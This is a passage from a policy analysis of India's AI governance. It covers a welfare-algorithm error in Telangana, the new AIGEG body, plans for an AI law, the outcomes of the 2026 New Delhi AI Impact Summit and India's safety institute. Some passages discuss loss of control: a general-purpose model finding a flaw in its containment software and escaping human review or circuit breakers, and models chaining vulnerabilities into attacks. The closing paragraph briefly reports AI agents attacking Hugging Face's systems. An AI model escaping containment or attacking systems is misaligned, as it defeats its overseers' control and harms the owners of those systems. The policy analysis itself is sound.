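Pattanaik also complains that almost all of India's AI rules are aimed at platforms and private companies, although the state uses these systems too. Pattanaik's example is Samagra Vedika, a platform that the southern state of Telangana used to check who qualified for welfare. It wrongly matched a widow's late husband, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, with a car owner who had a similar name, and she lost her subsidised rice. As Pattanaik retells the case, which Al Jazeera reported in 2024, officials trusted the system, nobody explained the decision, and no law required an official to review it. Thousands of other families lost their rations and had to prove that they were poor enough to get them back.

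Unlike the rejected job applicant, the widow could challenge the decision in court, because the Constitution binds the state. But a court case is a weak remedy for someone who has just lost a food ration. A statute could require notice, reasons and a check by an official before the ration stops.

Some of the committee's recommendations would have helped her, such as human review of critical decisions and training for officials who buy AI systems. But its practical guidance is for industry and regulators, with no separate part for government departments that use AI, and state governments, like companies, are free to ignore it. The committee's defenders have their weakest reply on this point. They can cite innovation and compliance costs when discussing start-ups, but those arguments do not explain why a welfare department should be able to cut off a family without giving reasons.

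The error was a false match between two people's records, made by a kind of software much older than chatbots. An AI law written mainly for language models and deepfakes could fail to cover it. Pattanaik therefore wants India to borrow the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act, which imposes duties according to how a system is used, and to hold the state to the same standard as business.

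### From the AIGG to the AIGEG

When MeitY released the Guidelines, its top civil servant, IT Secretary S. Krishnan, described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation" (quoted by Sinha). Prasada repeated in December 2025 that India did not need a general AI law at that stage.

The first sign of movement came with the new coordinating body. MeitY announced the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) on 13 April 2026, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The government portal Vikaspedia, in *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, presents it as giving formal effect to the Guidelines' recommendation. It differs from the AIGG that the committee proposed:

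| | AIGG, as proposed | AIGEG, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, with Prasada as vice-chair |
| Ministries and departments | Electronics and IT, home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms | Telecoms, economic affairs, science; also the National Security Council Secretariat |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog, Principal Scientific Adviser's office | Principal Scientific Adviser, chief economic adviser, head of NITI Aayog |
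| Regulators | RBI, TRAI, Competition Commission and others | None in IAPP's list |

The new group has the same core task that the committee proposed for the AIGG. PTI's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* described that task as coordinating policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators, which is almost exactly the committee's wording. The government added the effects of AI on jobs to the group's work, according to a reprint of the official release in The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*. MeitY also set up the TPEC to advise the group, as the committee had recommended.

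The new chair probably matters more than the new name, because a minister, unlike a scientific adviser, can take a bill to the cabinet. But the regulators that the committee expected to enforce everything seem to have lost their seats.

By the end of April, officials were discussing some form of legislation. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) cites unnamed senior officials as saying that the AIGEG would push for a unified legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, including developers of language models and chatbots. One official said that rules existed for internet companies but that AI presented "a different set of challenges". The committee had wanted to govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, so a framework for model developers would be a major change from that approach, even if it also included the regulatory sandboxes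 that the committee favoured.

### The promised law and the delayed paper

Krishnan made the change public on 3 July 2026, saying that India had dealt with its first concerns about AI by making new rules under existing laws, but that "we may need to make a new law". Krishnan's reason was that the technology was evolving and new threats were emerging, according to Kumar (2026) in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. Krishnan gave no timetable. Pattanaik quotes a slightly firmer version from the same month: "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Nadkarni reported that Krishnan said on 9 July that the government would consult different groups and begin drafting.

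On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. It would focus on safety, but also cover skills and making sure that nobody is left behind. According to IANS, he said that legislation alone could not govern AI, that India needed "a techno-legal solution", and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for the risks. Much of this resembles the Guidelines. Vaishnaw also dwelt on the harm deepfakes do, although Krishnan had cited them in July as a problem that existing law had managed to address.

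On 23 October, at a conference in New Delhi, Vaishnaw went further, saying that India now needs legislation and more rules because of the risks AI poses. He expected to publish the paper soon but gave no date. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had prompted the change. The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) also reported that consultations on legislation would start within weeks.

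The one-month period ended in early November. On 6 December the consultation paper had still not been published, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper added that the delay came amid global concerns about AI and encryption, but did not attribute this explanation to officials.

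The committee had allowed for a later law, but it expected incident reports and the results of voluntary measures to provide the evidence for binding rules. In the reported statements, neither Krishnan nor Vaishnaw cited such evidence. They spoke of new threats in general terms and did not say which gaps in existing law a new law would fill.

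## The Guidelines and the Safe and Trusted AI track at the 2026 summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of international AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025), and the first in a developing country. More than 100 countries sent delegations, and estimates of attendance range from 300,000 to 600,000. The organisers gave the summit three themes, People, Planet and Progress, which they called sutras. These are unrelated to the seven sutras in the Guidelines. Seven working groups, called chakras, did the preparatory work, and one of them covered Safe and Trusted AI.

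### The working group and its conclave

According to the official backgrounder, the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the Safe and Trusted AI group's job was to strengthen countries' capacity to govern AI and help them learn from one another. Ravindran chaired it for India, with Ambassador Garcia of Brazil and Yoichi Iida of Japan as co-chairs. The backgrounder reports over 100 countries across the seven groups but does not list each group's members.

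In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a podcast interview with Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India, Ravindran said that the members were all governments and international organisations, with no companies. He added that the three chairs never disagreed on substance, since Brazil and Japan shared India's view that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI. The chairs' agreement presumably made the group easier to run, but it also suggests that none of them was pressing for binding rules.

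The group held a conclave at IIT Madras, Ravindran's university, on 11 December 2025. The programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), shows that both of the group's eventual outputs were already being discussed. Some sessions covered an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository of datasets, benchmarks and tools with a focus on the Global South. The keynote speaker on this subject was Peter Mattson of MLCommons, a body that is funded by AI companies and maintains common tests for AI models. Other sessions covered how developing countries could turn governance principles into working rules. Companies could not join the group, but the provisional list of panellists included people from Microsoft, Anthropic, Infosys and Wipro.

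### What came out of New Delhi

The group produced two documents, which IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists as the Framework for the Trusted AI Commons and the Guidance Note on AI Governance.

The Commons is the repository from the conclave under a new name. According to *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Kochi think tank CPPR, it would hold benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, auditing instruments and methods for reducing bias. A government in Nigeria or Tanzania could use these to check an AI system for fairness before buying it. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. CPPR reported that UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed the Commons, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

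The guidance note lists the issues that a national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. Ravindran said that almost none of its supporters would have backed a prescriptive note. Nidhi Singh also put the number of endorsing countries at 22.

The summit's main diplomatic text was the New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). Its 92 endorsers are 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsers recognise the importance of secure AI systems, voluntary industry-led measures and "technical solutions". They also want policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. Finally, they recognise the Commons and its guidance note, and describe both as voluntary. The passage does not oblige any country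 to act on a particular risk.

Thirteen AI developers also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian firm Sarvam AI among the signatories. The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Rediff's *AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi* quotes IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw as saying the usage data would support policy on "jobs, skills and economic transformation". Ravindran reports that two companies declined to sign, but does not name them.

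### How much came from the Guidelines

The only direct evidence of influence is Ravindran's own account. He told Singh that the working group's base document "borrowed principles" from the Guidelines, and that several rounds of discussion then turned it into the final guidance note. Some of the institutions proposed in the Guidelines also appear in the note, as does the idea that a government should enable AI, by providing computing power and training, as well as regulate it.

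Ravindran led both groups, so he is in a good position to know, but he also has some reason to present his committee's work as influential. He did not say which principles remained after the negotiations. He insisted that the note was not a copy, because it discusses specific issues, whereas the Guidelines begin from principles.

For individual subjects, the evidence is mostly weaker:

| Subject | The Guidelines | The summit's texts | Link |
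|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding cooperation | Voluntary measures first, binding rules later if needed | The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times | Shared people for the guidance note; resemblance for the declaration |
| Techno-legal tools | Design systems to enforce legal requirements | "Technical solutions" in the declaration; auditing and bias tools in the Commons | Shared people for the Commons; resemblance for the declaration |
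| Evaluation in local languages and contexts | Locally relevant datasets; data and computing power for safety testing | The companies' second commitment; the Commons | Shared people for the Commons; resemblance for the commitment |
| Content authentication standards | Common standards in the medium term | Absent from the declaration and the company commitments | None visible |
| Incident reporting | A national database fed by local ones | Absent from the declaration and the company commitments | None visible |
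| India's approach as a model for the Global South | India as a leader in responsible AI governance | The declaration does not mention the Guidelines; the guidance note draws on them | Documented for the guidance note |

India would probably have offered voluntary terms even without the Guidelines. Sixteen companies had made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul in 2024, and the G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers was also voluntary. Ravindran explained the guidance note's light touch on diplomatic grounds, saying that countries differ too much to accept a single prescription.

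The Guidelines and the summit track match less closely on techno-legal tools than they appear to. A DEPA consent token enforces a rule by itself, but a benchmark in the Commons can only show that a model is biased, and someone has to act on the result. Ravindran played down this part of the Guidelines, saying that the technology "is not there yet" and that self-regulation and incident reporting are also needed.

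The Guidelines and the companies' commitments are closest in substance on local evaluation. MeitY's February 2026 summary of the Guidelines recommends culturally representative datasets and access to the resources needed for safety testing, and the companies agreed to test their models in more languages. Such testing is needed because a chatbot that answers medical questions well in English may do much worse in Marathi. But MLCommons was also building tests for underrepresented languages, so the companies could have got the idea from a source other than the Guidelines.

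The absence of content authentication is more surprising. Neither the declaration nor the company commitments mention labels, watermarks or deepfakes, even though MeitY's compulsory labelling rules for synthetic content took effect on 20 February, during the summit. India either did not press its firm domestic position or could not get others to accept it.

Incident reporting may have gone into the guidance note. Ravindran mentioned it in the same answer in which he said that parts of the Guidelines' "broader ecosystem" had gone into the note, but he did not say that it was one of those parts.

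The government clearly wanted to present the Guidelines to other countries. Five weeks after their release, a panel at the December conclave discussed "operationalising the AI Governance Guidelines" from a Global South perspective. In its February backgrounder, the Press Information Bureau described the Guidelines under the working group's heading, as part of India's national efforts. In July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, the junior foreign minister, cited them at a United Nations meeting in Geneva as an example of inclusive growth without stifling innovation, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

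None of this shows that another government has adopted the Guidelines. Ravindran claimed only that they are one example of how a country might turn the guidance note into a national policy. The Guidelines came first and the note borrowed from them, so a fit between the two is unsurprising.

### Did India move the summits away from frontier risk?

The first summit was held because of frontier risk, which is the danger from the most capable AI models, such as their use in cyberattacks or biological weapons, or humans losing control of them. Critics say that India dropped the subject, and the summit texts support this. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's and six in the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration has none. The repository's name also changed, from "AI Safety Commons" in December to "Trusted AI Commons" in February.

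A word count can mislead, and the New Delhi text does mention security and robustness, so the change in commitments is better evidence. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release. In New Delhi, the companies agreed to publish usage data and test models in more languages, which is useful but would not show whether a model can break into a power grid.

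CPPR also found India's position closer to the United States' than to Europe's, because India emphasised opportunity over risk and did not promote binding regulation. CPPR cited Amnesty International's complaint that AI summits had produced "soft governance instruments" and no meaningful action.

Ravindran answered the critics in June 2026. He mainly argued that, in a country where AI could improve basic health care and schooling for hundreds of millions of people, it was wrong to open the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". He preferred to encourage deployment and work out the safeguards during it. He also argued that trust is broader than safety, because AI should be safe and people should be able to see that it is.

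This is a reasonable argument for adding development to the agenda but a weaker one for removing frontier risk, because a summit with seven working groups had room for both. The argument depends heavily on the figure of 0.0001 percent, for which Ravindran gave no basis. If the true risk is even a few percent, poor countries have as much to lose as rich ones. A trusted system is also not necessarily safe, since people may trust one that nobody has tested properly.

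He also said that more than 60 percent of the summit's events had dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". That category is too broad to show how much of the summit dealt with safety, because it includes access, which the critics say displaced safety. His point about the usage data was better, because a government cannot plan for job losses without knowing how people use AI. He also counts it as a safety problem when a firm hands a job to a system that is not ready to act alone.

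Frontier risk did come up at the summit itself. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", but reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report there. That report covers dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer agrees in advance to take certain precautions if a model crosses a threshold. The declaration does not mention the report, dangerous capabilities or if-then commitments.

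### What the Guidelines say about loss of control

The Guidelines are stronger on loss of control than the declaration. The committee's main remedies were human review of critical decisions and circuit breakers for fast-acting systems. MeitY's summary refers to "mandating" human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. It also recommends audits and automated tools for auditing algorithms, which could help investigators reconstruct a failure.

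These measures suit a system with a known job. If a trading program starts selling wildly, the exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it. The measures are less suited to a general-purpose model that finds a flaw in the software meant to contain it. Such a model might never reach the point where a human reviews its decision, and the circuit breaker might be on a computer the model no longer uses. The committee focused on how banks and power companies deploy AI, so it offered little guidance on what a developer should check before releasing a powerful model.

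The gap soon became more important. By the time of the June interview, models could find software vulnerabilities on their own and chain them into attacks. Ravindran said that people had not really expected this, and called it alarming "if we are complacent". He thought that defenders could use the same models to repair their software first, but India would have to rely on foreign models because its own developers had concentrated on other uses. He was still fairly optimistic and expected automated vulnerability checks to become a routine part of testing code.

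### Why the United States signed

The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to endorse the Paris statement in 2025. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the New Delhi summit that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI. Brookings inferred that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing binding international rules and new governing bodies.

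Voluntary terms were probably necessary for an American signature, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The change in content seems to have been decisive. At Paris, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, complained of excessive regulation and "hand-wringing about safety", while Britain wanted more on national security. The New Delhi text replaced safety with security and gave most of its space to adoption and access.

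The terms were also easy for other governments to accept. Russia and Ukraine endorsed the declaration, as did China, Iran and Israel. This is a diplomatic success for India, which wanted the widest possible support for the text, but a document that all these governments can accept is unlikely to require much of any of them. The United States did not endorse the Commons, which is also voluntary but involves some work.

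### After the summit

By June 2026 the Commons had still not launched publicly. Ravindran said his colleagues had begun gathering resources for it and an announcement would come soon. He added that it had not received enough money to develop anything new. It would start as a catalogue of other people's tests and tools, in the hope that its gaps would attract research funding later. The OECD had agreed to highlight the Commons' material in its own repositories. Ravindran hoped countries would commit more resources at the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

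The company commitments have no enforcement mechanism. In *The Big Picture*, the consultancy The Asia Group expected companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, whose reporting framework is also voluntary. The Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI, an unofficial product of the summit, brings together research institutes and civil society groups. It has the IndiaAI Mission's approval but no government backing.

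The AISI was supposed to represent India in the international network of safety institutes, which grew out of the Seoul summit and is still convened by the American institute. But the AISI's status is unclear. The Guidelines treated it as an existing body, while the government's backgrounder of 8 February 2026 said that India "is establishing" it. On 1 October, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

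Six days later Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, indicated that the institute had yet to be formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). He said that 13 projects were in place under the mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar, the same number as in February, and that more would follow once the institute was formally in place. No joint testing by the AISI with its foreign counterparts has come to light since the summit. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same time that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". India is nonetheless due to host a global collection of such benchmarks.

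During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. Shrivastava objected that India and other countries should be part of any process that leads to regulation. He said AI needed proper regulation and guardrails, citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
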